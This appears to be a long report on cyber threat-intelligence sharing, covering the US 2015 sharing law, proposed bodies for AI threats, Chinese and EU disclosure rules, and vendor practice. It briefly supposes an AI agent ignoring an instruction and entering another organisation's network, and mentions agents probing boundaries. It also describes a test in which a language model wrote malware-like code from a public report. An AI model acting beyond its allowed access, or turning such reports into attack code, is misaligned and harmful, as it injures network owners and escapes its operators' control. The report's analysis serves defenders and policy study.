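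The first protection is against lawsuits. A court must promptly dismiss any suit against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* contains this provision and also states that the Act creates no duty for a company to share indicators, or to warn or act on indicators it receives. Without that last rule, a hospital might prefer not to receive warnings, in case a patient's lawyer later asked why it had ignored one.

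The second protection is from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Banks can exchange indicators for cybersecurity purposes without breaking that law, but the Act doesn't permit them to fix prices or swap customer lists. FS-ISAC's rules also forbid members to discuss prices or sales plans.

The third exempts indicators from public-records requests. U.S. Code's *Sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the Federal Government* requires federal agencies to withhold such material "without discretion," and the exemption extends to state and local records laws. Journalists and campaigners often put documents they obtain through these requests online, where crawlers can find them. The exemption prevents this for everything it covers, whether or not the text would help an attacker.

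Governments may not use shared indicators to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, though the indicators may inform new security regulations. According to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, the Act also protects attorney-client privilege and the confidentiality of commercial information that companies give the government.

These protections show which consequences companies feared, or at least which ones they persuaded Congress to remove. A company that reports a break-in worries about plaintiffs, regulators, reporters and antitrust enforcers, and about losing control of its trade secrets. Of the four reasons, these worries fall mostly under harm to the victim or source, and partly under commercial value. The Act's protections would be much the same whether or not companies also worried about helping attackers, because Congress can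 order a court to dismiss a lawsuit but can't stop an attacker from learning from a document. The provision that comes closest to addressing that worry requires recipients to use a security control to prevent unauthorized access to what they receive.

The Act does less than the centers do to hide the victim's identity. According to govinfo's text of the sharing rules, a company must remove information that it knows is about a specific individual and that isn't directly related to the threat. This doesn't cover a company's name, so FS-ISAC removes the bank's name under its own rules. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent reviews by inspectors general have found no personal information shared in violation of the Act.

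The Act can also make a label more binding than TLP alone does. Anyone who receives an indicator from another organization under the Act must comply with lawful restrictions that the source places on its "sharing or use." A bank that posted an AMBER indicator on its blog would break that duty and could lose its protection from a lawsuit over the posting. Because the restrictions can cover use, a source could also ban AI training on the indicator, and the same duty would apply. Like TLP, though, the rule binds recipients, so it would be hard to apply to a developer whose crawler found a leaked copy.

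Legal protection hasn't made companies the main contributors to the government's program. The Congressional Research Service says that Automated Indicator Sharing, which implements the Act, mostly distributes indicators from government agencies. Companies may prefer to share through their ISACs, or they may hold back for reasons that no law removes.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Congress passed the Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* reports that Congress revived it on 12 November and extended it to 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days, until a funding bill enacted on 3 February renewed it through 30 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. Before that date, another stopgap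 extended it to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), published on 23 November, the Act still had 18 days left. So it was in force at the start of December, but would lapse within days unless Congress acted.

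Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version of the annual defense bill contained a ten-year extension of the law and the Senate version did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, would support a long renewal only with new limits on the agency CISA, which he says has threatened free speech. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials wanted a plain extension. Thirty-five business groups wrote to the negotiators in support of the ten-year version, arguing that AI lets attackers exploit newly found weaknesses at machine speed and defenders can't share quickly without legal certainty.

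The lapses should help show how much the protections matter. If companies stay silent mainly from fear of lawsuits, sharing should have fallen sharply in October 2025 and recovered after 12 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that the first lapse had "quietly reshaped" how organizations should approach sharing, but this was advice to clients and did not measure whether companies shared less. The Congressional Research Service expects companies to be less willing to share without the Act, and warns that the market for outside security services may even collapse. The warning of collapse looks too strong, since the market survived the six-week first lapse. A permanent expiry could still do more damage than a lapse that companies expect Congress to end.

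### New bodies for AI threats

The 2015 Act doesn't specifically address artificial intelligence. A company can share the address of a server that attacked its chatbot with some confidence that the Act applies, but it would have less confidence when reporting that its own AI agent had ignored an instruction and entered somebody else's network. Governments and companies have proposed several bodies that might handle such reports.

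The AI-ISAC is a proposed US center for sharing intelligence on AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. The White House called for it in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, with the Department of Homeland Security in the lead. The plan set no membership rules and did not specify what the center would publish. AI companies might fit more easily into the existing system if they formed their own sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urged the government to take that step and make CISA the lead agency.

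In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the government also planned to have AI developers and providers of essential services exchange information on vulnerabilities. By November, a White House AI task force was working without CISA. Experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said that CISA's absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) said that the task force had discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, which suggests that many such attacks still go unreported.

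The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most capable AI models, admits a much smaller group. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum described these categories publicly, but the information goes to the signatories. A flaw that lets users bypass one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model, so developers have good reason to tell each other about it without making it public.

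The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would be broader. More than 120 technology organizations in NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance announced the plan on 4 August 2026 (Muncaster, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, 2026). Under the draft, organizations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, SAFE would promptly notify anyone affected, and no single vendor could control the findings. The backers said the process would apply equally to open and proprietary AI systems. They have not settled who could join, and they invited the wider community to help write the guidelines.

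Existing channels handle near misses worst. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, the incident never becomes public, although other companies running similar systems need to know about it. There may also be no patch or vulnerability number, because the same agent can behave differently the next time. Companies would presumably share near misses only if SAFE left their names out.

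The raw reports would stay confidential, but SAFE could publish detection rules, recommended settings, incident response guidance and reusable tests. The tests raise the same problem as the hospital's backup trick. A test that reliably shows whether an agent will cross a boundary has to recreate the situation in which agents cross it, and an attacker could use that situation to make an agent misbehave. Removing the reporting company's name would not prevent this. The draft principles cover confidentiality and independent governance but include no step for judging how much a published test would help an attacker.

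## Official lists of details that should not be published

The Traffic Light Protocol and the ISACs' contracts restrict who may read a text, but some governments have also written rules about what a text may contain, whoever reads it. China drafted the most detailed list. On 20 November 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, asked for comments on rules it had drafted with the Ministry of Public Security for publishing threat information. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives the full text in English.

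The draft covered much more than technical reports. It defined threat information to include any description of an attack's intention, methods, tools, process or results, and anything that might reveal a network's weaknesses. The rules applied to newspapers, blogs, messaging apps, online storage, conferences and hacking competitions. Anyone who ran such a platform would have to delete content that broke the rules and report it to the authorities.

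### The seven items in the 2019 draft

Article 4 lists seven kinds of content that published threat information may not include. It does not give reasons, but they are usually fairly clear from the wording.

The first item is the source code of viruses, trojans and ransomware, along with the methods for producing them. Source code, the text a programmer writes, is listed because attackers can adapt it much more easily than a finished program. Analysts could still describe what a piece of malware does, so most of Dragos' public account of CRASHOVERRIDE would probably have been acceptable.

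The second item is programs and tools "especially used" to attack networks, disable their defenses or steal data. Many security tools serve both attackers and defenders, and the draft doesn't explain how to classify them. Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog, summarized the item as a ban on "descriptions of software and tools" such as these, which would ban the publication of a large share of ordinary malware reports. In DigiChina's translation, the item bars only the tools themselves.

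The third item is detailed information that would let someone repeat an attack or intrusion in full. It comes closest to what a developer would want to filter from training data, because it depends on what a reader could do with the text. But "complete repetition" is a hard standard to meet. In the invented hospital case, the long summary explains step by step how to make the backup software erase its copies. A gang repeating the whole attack would also need a stolen password and some ransomware, so the author could argue that the summary was allowed. Two authors could also publish different halves of a method without either breaking the rule.

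The fourth item is the content of leaked data. A newspaper could report that a hospital had lost patient records but could not print the records. This restriction mainly protects the victims, although publishing a list of leaked passwords would also help attackers.

The fifth item covers the plans, layout, equipment and software source code of specific networks, and the sixth covers their risk assessments, inspection reports and security plans. This material would help someone attack the network it describes and could embarrass the operator, but it would teach an attacker little about breaking into other networks. The fifth item could also prohibit useful advice. The TRISIS report revealed that the plant had left a controller's key in the wrong position, and a Chinese author who published the same detail about a Chinese plant might have broken the rule.

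The last item is any other content that "may be directly used to harm the normal functioning of networks." Officials could have used this item against the hospital summary if the third didn't apply. The phrase is so broad that authors can't tell in advance what it covers.

The list does not mention indicators, so its authors were apparently not thinking about loss of detection.

### The 2021 rules on exploit code

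China does not appear to have adopted the 2019 draft. New America's *Translation* (2019) explained that the draft seemed designed to fill a gap in the Cybersecurity Law, which required people who publish information about vulnerabilities, viruses and attacks to follow "relevant national provisions" without specifying them. The legislature amended the law in October 2025, but CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) shows that it still does not specify those provisions. Serious violations of this requirement can bring a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or about $147,000.

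Some of the draft's content has become law, or may become law, through other legislation. The Cybersecurity Law bans providing programs or tools made specifically for intrusion or data theft, and the police can detain offenders for up to 15 days. In January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security proposed a cybercrime law, NPC Observer's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), that would ban spreading the design plans, network layouts and core source code of important information systems. This ban resembles the fifth item of the 2019 list, which suggests that the list was not already in force. The proposed law would also require AI providers to detect and stop users who generate malicious code in bulk, but it does not specifically regulate training data.

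In July 2021, three Chinese agencies issued binding rules on vulnerabilities, which took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists what researchers may not do. They may not publish a vulnerability before the product's maker has taken steps to fix it, unless they assess the case with the maker and report it to two ministries. When they publish, they must include a remedy or preventive measure. They also may not reveal details of vulnerabilities in systems that operators are using, or exaggerate the danger.

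A separate rule on exploit code bans publishing or providing programs and tools made specifically for using product vulnerabilities to endanger cybersecurity. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, interpret this as a ban on publishing proof-of-concept code, which researchers write to show that someone can exploit a vulnerability. The wording leaves some doubt, since a harmless demonstration endangers nothing until someone alters it. A cautious researcher would still keep the code private, because breaking the rule can lead to fines and the loss of a business license.

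The ban on exploit tools also has no end date. Once a patch is available, defenders can use proof-of-concept code to check that the patch works on their own systems, but the rule makes no exception for this.

The agencies narrowed the ban while drafting it. According to DigiChina's *Translation*, an earlier draft from June 2019 would also have barred researchers from publishing "methods" and "procedures" for exploiting vulnerabilities. The final rules mention only programs and tools. A Chinese researcher can therefore apparently explain in prose how an exploit works once the maker has fixed the vulnerability, as long as the code stays private. This distinction matters less when a language model can write working code from a clear explanation.

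The 2021 rules remain in use. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) includes them in its guide to current Chinese law. On 10 November 2026, 18 platforms that collect vulnerability reports signed a pact on how they would assess, handle and publish those reports, according to Yicai's *首批18家网络产品安全漏洞收集平台签署自律公约* (2026).

### Shielding networks and informing officials first

Critics objected that the 2019 draft would protect badly run networks from public scrutiny. Caixin Global's *Making Reference to ‘State Secrets,’ China Moves to Restrict Vulnerability Disclosures* (2019) described the draft as the authorities' first attempt to limit discussion of how vulnerable Chinese networks were to hacking. The fifth and sixth items support this criticism. Under them, a journalist could not publish an inspection report showing that a hospital had ignored basic precautions, even if the report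 contained nothing a competent attacker would need.

The draft would also have required authors to seek the operator's written opinion before publishing a weakness in a specific network. Caixin Global explained that this would not apply if the operator had fixed the weakness or if the author had notified the authorities at least 30 days earlier. Inside Privacy understood the rule to require the operator's approval, which would let a negligent operator block publication for a month. In DigiChina's translation, the author only has to ask for an opinion.

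Authors would have had to report an attack to the police before publishing anything about it. They would have had to notify the regulator and the police before publishing a broader analysis of threats in a region, and the relevant ministry if the analysis concerned a sector such as energy or finance. TechNode cautioned that this could delay warnings to affected people and companies.

The CAC replied in a published Q&A that notification was not an "administrative license." Authors would have to inform officials but would not have to wait for permission. This differs from censorship before publication, but it only partly answers the objection, because officials would still get advance notice and platforms would still have to delete anything that broke Article 4, including its broad last item. The draft did require permission to use the words "early warning" in a title. The CAC explained that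 the phrase carries official authority in Chinese cybersecurity. A false alert with that title could cause alarm.

The 2021 rules raised a stronger version of the same concern, because they require companies to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not tell anyone abroad about an undisclosed vulnerability except the product's maker, and they need police approval to publish vulnerabilities during major national events. In The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*, Katie Moussouris, who helped establish the practice of paying researchers for bug reports, warned that any other government that copied the reporting rule would build up a collection of unpatched vulnerabilities that its adversaries would want to steal.

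Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the Chinese reports with the national incident response team, whose partners can access them through the team's own database. The partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, and a military contractor connected to the hack of the US health insurer Anthem. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using a growing number of previously unknown vulnerabilities and called this a "likely" result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. The evidence that these organizations can see the reports is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have used them in attacks.

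The rules also seem to have reduced what the public can read. The national response team published fewer vulnerabilities in its database after the rules took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing ones affecting industrial control systems. Cary and Del Rosso think the team was probably waiting for patches. A crawler would have found less there that could help an attacker, but plant operators would also have found less about weaknesses in their own equipment.

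Secrecy before a patch offers little protection when attackers can find the same vulnerability themselves. InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), summarizing an essay by the journalist Chang Che, describes a critical vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of the world's websites. Researchers at a Californian company used an OpenAI model to find it in August 2026 and told PHP's developers, but attackers tried to exploit it before the patch came out. A week after the vulnerability became public, the United States had patched more than a quarter of its potentially vulnerable services and China only 4%. Che argues that China's centralized system is better at collecting vulnerabilities than at getting them fixed. The PHP figures fit that argument, but one case can't show whether the gap came from disclosure rules or from differences in how companies maintain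 their servers.

### When the EU lets officials delay a report

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers report vulnerabilities to officials too, but only if attackers are already exploiting them. They must also report severe security incidents that affect their products. The report goes to a national incident response team, which must pass it without delay to the teams in other member states where the product is on sale. The teams exchange these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

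In exceptional circumstances the first team may hold a report back. The European Commission set out the conditions in European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), which is now in force. The team must conclude that the risks of passing on the report outweigh the benefits and that handling restrictions such as TLP or PAP would not reduce those risks enough. At least one of four further conditions must also apply:

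- The manufacturer expects to have a patch or other protective measure ready within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information to create a way of exploiting the vulnerability.
- The team can give the others enough information to protect themselves without sending the full report.
- The team is acting as an intermediary between a researcher and a manufacturer who have not yet agreed to disclosure.

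The condition about exploits is an unusually clear attempt to define what helps attackers. The Commission explains that a report could occasionally enable someone with limited skills and resources to create an exploit "without additional research." Its example is a program whose vulnerable version differs only slightly from an earlier, safe one. An attacker who knew which version was affected could compare the two and look for the vulnerability in the few changed lines. A short report could therefore be dangerous without containing any code, and a search for exploit programs would miss it.

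This condition differs from the third item of China's 2019 list in two ways. The EU's version considers how much skill and further work an attacker would need, while the Chinese version depends on whether the text covers the whole attack. The EU delay also ends when a patch or other effective protection becomes available, while the Chinese draft had no such end point. The report may still contain the same dangerous information by then, but defenders can act on it.

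The response team can also withhold a report from another team that has suffered a security breach or seems unable to keep the report confidential. If the shared platform has been compromised, the response team can wait to share the report until the platform is safe again.

The Act has another exception for ENISA, which normally sees reports at the same time as the first national team. The European Union's *Article 16 Establishment of a single reporting platform* (2024) lets a manufacturer declare that attackers have exploited the vulnerability in only one member state, that wider sharing would create an imminent high risk, or that it would probably reveal information contrary to the "essential interests" of the state concerned. ENISA then receives only general information until the full report goes out. The risk condition concerns information that could help attackers, but a state's essential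 interests could include matters that have little to do with cybersecurity.

Some of the objections to the EU rules resembled those to the Chinese ones. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition, HPC Comment on EU CRA Delegated Act* summarizes two industry groups' comments on the Commission's draft. Both pointed out that most member states have no law or formal policy on how their governments may use the vulnerability information they receive, and one warned that governments could use it for intelligence or surveillance. The groups also wanted a more flexible 72-hour limit because manufacturers often need longer to develop and test a fix, but the Commission kept the limit.

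These delays determine when officials in one country tell officials in another. They don't directly control publication, and a researcher who finds the same vulnerability independently can still write about it. The EU rules are therefore useful here mainly because they define which details are dangerous.

### How the rules compare

The table shows how the two Chinese texts and the EU rules treat each type of detail. The reasons are partly inferred from the wording, and "state interests" is not one of the four reasons used so far.

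| Type of detail | China's 2019 draft | China's 2021 rules | EU delay rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware source code | Barred: help to attackers | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Exploit code and attack tools | Barred: help to attackers | Barred: help to attackers | Delay possible if the report is enough to create an exploit: help to attackers |
| Steps for repeating an attack | Barred if complete: help to attackers | No specific rule once the maker has acted | Delay possible on the same ground: help to attackers |
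| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Operator's opinion or 30 days' notice for specific networks: harm to the victim, help to attackers | Barred until the maker acts, with exceptions: help to attackers | Delay possible in exceptional cases: help to attackers |
| Leaked data | Barred: harm to the victim | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Layout and equipment of a specific network | Barred: harm to the victim, help to attackers | Details of vulnerabilities in systems in use barred: same reasons | No specific rule |
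| Security assessments of a specific network | Barred: harm to the victim, help to attackers | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Politically sensitive information | Separate rules for state secrets: state interests | No publication during major events without approval: state interests | ENISA may receive only a summary: state interests |

The three sets of rules agree most closely on information that lets a reader exploit a vulnerability with little further work. TLP 2.0 mentions this hazard only in its misuse test for CLEAR. The 2021 Chinese rules and the EU rules also agree that details of a vulnerability become safer to share once a fix exists.

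The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Special Publication 800-150, a voluntary guide to exchanging threat information, in 2016. The guide advises organizations to remove or disguise sensitive fields, such as internal addresses in network logs and personal details in phishing emails, before they share data. This protects the organization that shares the data and the people who appear in it. A company could follow the advice and still share a malware sample, because removing the victim's details leaves the malicious code intact.

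Official rules reflect what regulators fear, and security companies may have other worries. A company may lose customers when its paid report leaks, or lose track of an attacker when a blog post reveals the address of a server it is watching. The table omits both risks. Regulators don't lose customers to leaks, and they usually aren't the ones watching the server.

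## What practitioners say they withhold, and cases where they did

When researchers ask security analysts what makes sharing intelligence difficult, they mostly mention private information. The analysts say little about the risk of teaching somebody to attack, but researchers seldom ask about it. That risk comes up more often when companies explain particular decisions, such as Microsoft's 2025 decision to stop sending exploit code to some Chinese firms.

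### Protecting the victim and the source

*A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who routinely produce and share threat intelligence at five organizations. It asked about their biggest problems when sharing and let them choose several answers.

| Problem | Chosen by (of 18) | Closest of the four reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Making sure the intelligence exposes no private information | 17 | Harm to the victim or source |
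| Converting it into the formats that different channels need | 7 | None |
| Complying with regulations | 6 | Harm to the victim or source, if the rule protects personal data |
| Enforcing limits on passing it further | 6 | Any of them |

Elsewhere in the paper, Vasan and colleagues say the practitioners' main concern is the exposure of private information. The count doesn't quite support that, because it measures how many people have the problem, not how serious they think it is.

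The researchers did not ask practitioners what they leave out of their reports or why they decide not to publish. The survey's answer options also didn't include helping attackers, loss of detection or commercial value. Practitioners could have added any of these under "Other," but the only written answer to this question was about inconsistent formats and terminology. People tend to choose from the options they are given, so the survey is weak evidence that analysts don't worry about helping attackers.

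It is more informative about what analysts remove. In an example from Vasan and colleagues, an employee opens a malicious PDF, and the attacker then steals data from the company's network. Before sharing a report, the analyst deletes the employee's email address and the names of internal machines. The analyst keeps the address of the attacker's server and the vulnerability the attacker used, because other organizations need them to check their own systems. Like the redactions NIST recommends, these edits leave the report just as useful to an imitator.

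Companies may soon automate this step. Fourteen of the 18 practitioners thought AI could help find and remove private information. In the researchers' tests on incident reports, three language models found nearly every detail that identified the victim, provided the instructions put privacy first.

Earlier research on sharing has a similar emphasis. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review of mathematical models, lists economic costs and security or privacy concerns among the barriers. For *SMEs' Confidentiality Concerns for Security Information Sharing* (2020), researchers asked security chiefs at small and medium-sized firms whether they would be more motivated to share information if they could choose to stay anonymous and were told how others would use it. Both assurances address a firm's fear of exposure rather than the danger to outsiders. The researchers piloted the interviews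 at three firms and then approached four.

Publishing can also harm the people who publish. Guerrero-Saade (2016) described the risks of investigating government espionage in *The ethics and perils of APT research*, which he had presented at a conference in 2015 while working at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat," the industry's usual term for a skilled and patient attacker, often one working for a state. Guerrero-Saade warned that a spy agency might retaliate against a company that exposed its operation, for example by shutting it out of government contracts. The agency might also threaten a researcher's residence permit or try blackmail.

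According to Guerrero-Saade, companies sometimes drop a sensitive investigation under government pressure, even when a customer has asked for it. A dropped investigation leaves no report to label or leak, so outsiders would find such cases very hard to count.

He also raised a worry that fits none of the four reasons, because withholding would protect the attacker. A government may use the same malware to watch both extremists and opposition politicians. A security company can't protect the politicians without also alerting the extremists. Some researchers answer that malicious code undermines trust in computers whatever its purpose, and that spies can go back to conventional methods.

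### Keeping attackers unaware

For *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners about how they investigate such attacks and work out who was responsible. Seven stressed the value of trusted circles, where analysts privately exchange details they can't make public. One incident responder was concerned about losing detection, and said that when a group is trying to avoid being tracked, "you don't want to give away too much." Another participant ran a circle of about 150 analysts who exchanged information every day, for example by asking whether anyone had seen a particular piece of malware.

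The interviews were not about publication, so the other eight practitioners may also withhold information. One participant complained that investigations stalled when colleagues shared details only with people who needed to know them, and another hoped the industry would report more openly on these groups.

Guerrero-Saade wrote that companies withhold the identities of particular victims from their public reports, along with features of the malware and the attackers' infrastructure that could lead to further discoveries. He considered this the closest that private companies came to the strategic judgment of an intelligence agency.

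Attackers read what defenders publish. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues cite leaked internal messages from the Conti ransomware gang, which include several discussions of public security posts. They write that attackers often learn from such posts how defenders work and then adapt.

### Turning a published analysis into malware

In September 2025, Flores and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro reported a test of whether published analysis can also help someone write malware. They used the company's public report on the tools of Earth Alux, an espionage group active in Asia and Latin America, and had a language model write programs with similar capabilities.

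The model produced code that imitated the group's first-stage backdoor, how the malware communicated with its operators and how it stayed on an infected machine. The researchers then had it produce a second version in another programming language. The code resembled the original as far as the public report had described it, but it was incomplete, and someone with technical skill would still have had to turn it into a working tool. The researchers concluded that more detailed reports lead to more accurate code.

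The test shows that a report can give an attacker a head start, but it doesn't measure how much the report helps. Flores and colleagues give no success rate and don't describe testing the model without the report. Some of the code may have come from the model's general knowledge of how backdoors work. The testers were malware specialists, who could judge the output and ask for corrections in ways a beginner could not. But models have improved since 2025, so finishing the code may now take less skill.

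The researchers gave the model the report when they asked for the code, rather than training a model on it, so removing the report from the training data would not have prevented the result.

Experts can also reconstruct whole attacks from public reports. To get realistic evidence for their experiments, Vasan and colleagues replayed five real campaigns on a small network they had built. For each campaign, they worked from the full text of a published incident report and carried out 10 to 22 steps across four to eight machines. A report that allows this comes close to the "complete repetition" that China's 2019 draft would have banned. But these were security researchers on their own network, and a novice attacking a defended company would have a much harder time.

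The copied code might be most useful to skilled attackers. heise's *Vibe malware* concluded from Trend Micro's test that copying seemed less attractive to beginners than to groups that want to mislead investigators. Such a group could imitate a rival's malware so that investigators blamed the rival. Flores and colleagues think this would mainly fool analysts who identify attackers by their methods and indicators without also considering their victims and infrastructure.

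### Whether to publish less detail

Flores and colleagues recommend that security companies continue to publish, but first test how someone might misuse a detailed description with a language model. They say the benefits to defenders significantly outweigh the risks, although they measured neither. They also don't say what test result should make a company cut a passage. A company would need such a threshold to act on the test, because almost any detailed report would help a model a little.

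In *How ‘Vibe-Coded’ Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters* (Williams, 2025), Robert McArdle, one of the researchers, said the idea came from his team's own use of AI to write code. The more detailed the specification they gave a model, the better the code, and a thorough malware report is effectively a specification for the malware. McArdle still opposed moving the details into private exchanges between vendors, which he said would create "a second-class tier of defenders" because the people who most need the information often have no partnership with a large vendor. A hospital with two security staff and no subscription would probably be among them.

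McArdle also made the opposing case, for less technical reports. In Teiss' *Agentic AI as a cyber-threat*, he wrote that the way forward was probably to publish higher-level reports that describe a campaign's context and methods without going deeply into its code. ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* reported that he wanted the industry to consider toning down the technical detail.

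The two positions are compatible if everyone gets the same shorter report, but not if companies keep writing the long version and give it only to partners, which is how the second tier would arise. McArdle's best suggestion to Williams was that authors should ask whether readers need a low-level detail or whether it is only there to show off the analysis. Cutting the details that only show off avoids the conflict, because defenders don't need them.

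Tim Chase of Orca Security, a cloud security company, told Williams that attackers will share information among themselves anyway and that "if we stop publishing, we just blind the good guys." He made an exception for critical infrastructure, where he thought companies might limit some details to verified participants. The exception seems reasonable, because power plants and pipelines have fewer defenders to inform and an attack on them could do more damage.

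Shorter reports would reduce the risk only if a model needs the missing detail, and for some software vulnerabilities it may not. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) described fixing a vulnerability in cohttp, an open-source web library. Minutes after publicly posting the proposed fix, Madhavapeddy saw strangers probing a live web server for the same bug. Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could also find the exploit from a rough idea of the bug.

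An agent looking for a bug in open-source software can read all of the code, so even a vague hint is enough to guide its search. A model given a vague description of an espionage toolkit has to invent much more, and Trend Micro's result suggests that the gaps would be noticeable in the output. Leaving out details may therefore still work for malware reports, even though it delays attackers only briefly when the vulnerability is in open-source code.

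### Microsoft's early warnings

Microsoft shared dangerous details only with recipients it chose. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security companies early information about vulnerabilities in Microsoft products so that they can prepare protections before the vulnerabilities become public. Some members also received proof-of-concept code, which helps defenders harden their systems quickly but which attackers can adapt.

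In July 2025, attackers began exploiting vulnerabilities in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organization. Satter reported in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft had notified the program's members of the vulnerabilities on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. The timing led some experts to suspect that a member had misused the information. Microsoft and others blamed at least some of the attacks on Beijing, which denied any involvement.

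Microsoft told reporters on 20 August that several Chinese firms would no longer receive proof-of-concept code through its early-warning program. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025), it had made the change the month before, for members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. China requires such reports within two days. Windows Central reported that about a dozen Chinese companies belonged to the program, and that affected members would get a general written description of each vulnerability at the same time as the patch. Their customers would then lose the head start the program is meant to provide.

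This is the clearest case here of withholding something because it could help attackers. The code identifies no victim, and Microsoft did not withhold it to sell it. Microsoft acknowledged that recipients could exploit the information and said it takes known and confidential steps to prevent misuse. Its contract already prohibited members from taking part in attacks, but could not override a member's legal duty to report to its government.

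The case is weaker as evidence of a leak. Microsoft declined to disclose the status of its investigation, and the timing would also fit attackers who found the vulnerabilities on their own. Microsoft also had a reputation to protect after the attacks on its customers, and a visible restriction helped show that it was responding.

The other members could still receive the code, so Microsoft evidently thought it was useful to defenders. An article in SC Media goes further and argues for releasing proof-of-concept code publicly. It says defenders need to know how a vulnerability works, not only that it exists, and that they now sometimes build protections as fast as attackers build exploits. The argument is more convincing once a patch exists.

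### Dragos' delayed report on PIPEDREAM

Dragos discovered PIPEDREAM, a set of tools for attacking industrial controllers, in early 2022. Unusually, it found the tools before anyone had used them to cause damage. As with TRISIS, the company held back its public report until the information was coming out through other channels. It explained that attackers can often use public information faster than industrial operators can react to it, so operators need as much time as possible.

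Dragos said that PIPEDREAM mostly used the controllers' normal functions and did not depend on vulnerabilities in them, so a patch alone would not have removed the danger. Its advice to plant operators included changing default passwords, restricting network connections to the controllers and disabling a discovery service in cooperation with the plant's staff.

The public report lists the controllers at risk and the network ports to watch, matches the tools to 36 techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalog and outlines a possible attack in five phases. It does not include the tools' code or a list of indicators. Dragos again advised defenders to look for the attackers' methods instead. Nobody had yet used the tools for an attack, so a list of hashes and addresses might not have been much use.

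A detail may be missing from a report because the publisher never had it. Dragos noted in its TRISIS report that it had not received the two external files containing the replacement logic, so it could not have published an analysis of them.

Dragos' paying customers received information about PIPEDREAM before the report came out. According to a webinar timeline from Dragos (2022), subscribers to its WorldView service received several advisories and later more detailed technical guidance. Customers of its monitoring software received updates that could detect the tools. As with TRISIS, delaying the report therefore also had commercial value.

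### How vendors profit from publishing and withholding

Commercial value can be a reason to publish as well as to withhold. In Guerrero-Saade's account, a security company typically investigates for one customer, then offers the results to other victims and to likely targets in the same sector. Finally, it removes the details that could identify the first customer and releases a public version. He wrote that the purpose of the public version was publicity, which attracted buyers for the company's closed reports and earned the respect of other researchers.

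This gives a vendor a reason to publish details that impress other specialists, even if most defenders don't need them. It also means sales and marketing staff influence the decision. Guerrero-Saade complained that these staff judged it by measurable business results and could not recognize when a sale or an announcement would do harm.

He expected that companies would stop publishing such reports if they gave someone the authority to weigh these decisions strategically, and would instead serve only selected partners and avoid provoking intelligence agencies. This has not happened across the industry; Trend Micro and others still publish detailed analyses. He also expected that customers in a fully closed market would have trouble telling real threats from invented ones, because outside researchers could no longer check vendors' work. He suggested certification, independent reviewers or an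 encrypted system for comparing vendors' findings. Interviews with buyers of paid intelligence can show what customers value, but buyers may not know what a vendor removed before delivery.

Stated reasons need some caution because they usually make the speaker look good. A company sounds more responsible saying it delayed a report to protect power plants than saying it wanted to sell the information first. Trend Micro also has an interest in arguing for continued publication, because it gets publicity from its research. McArdle's point about small defenders doesn't depend on his employer's motives, but the claim that the benefits outweigh the risks needs evidence from someone with less to gain.

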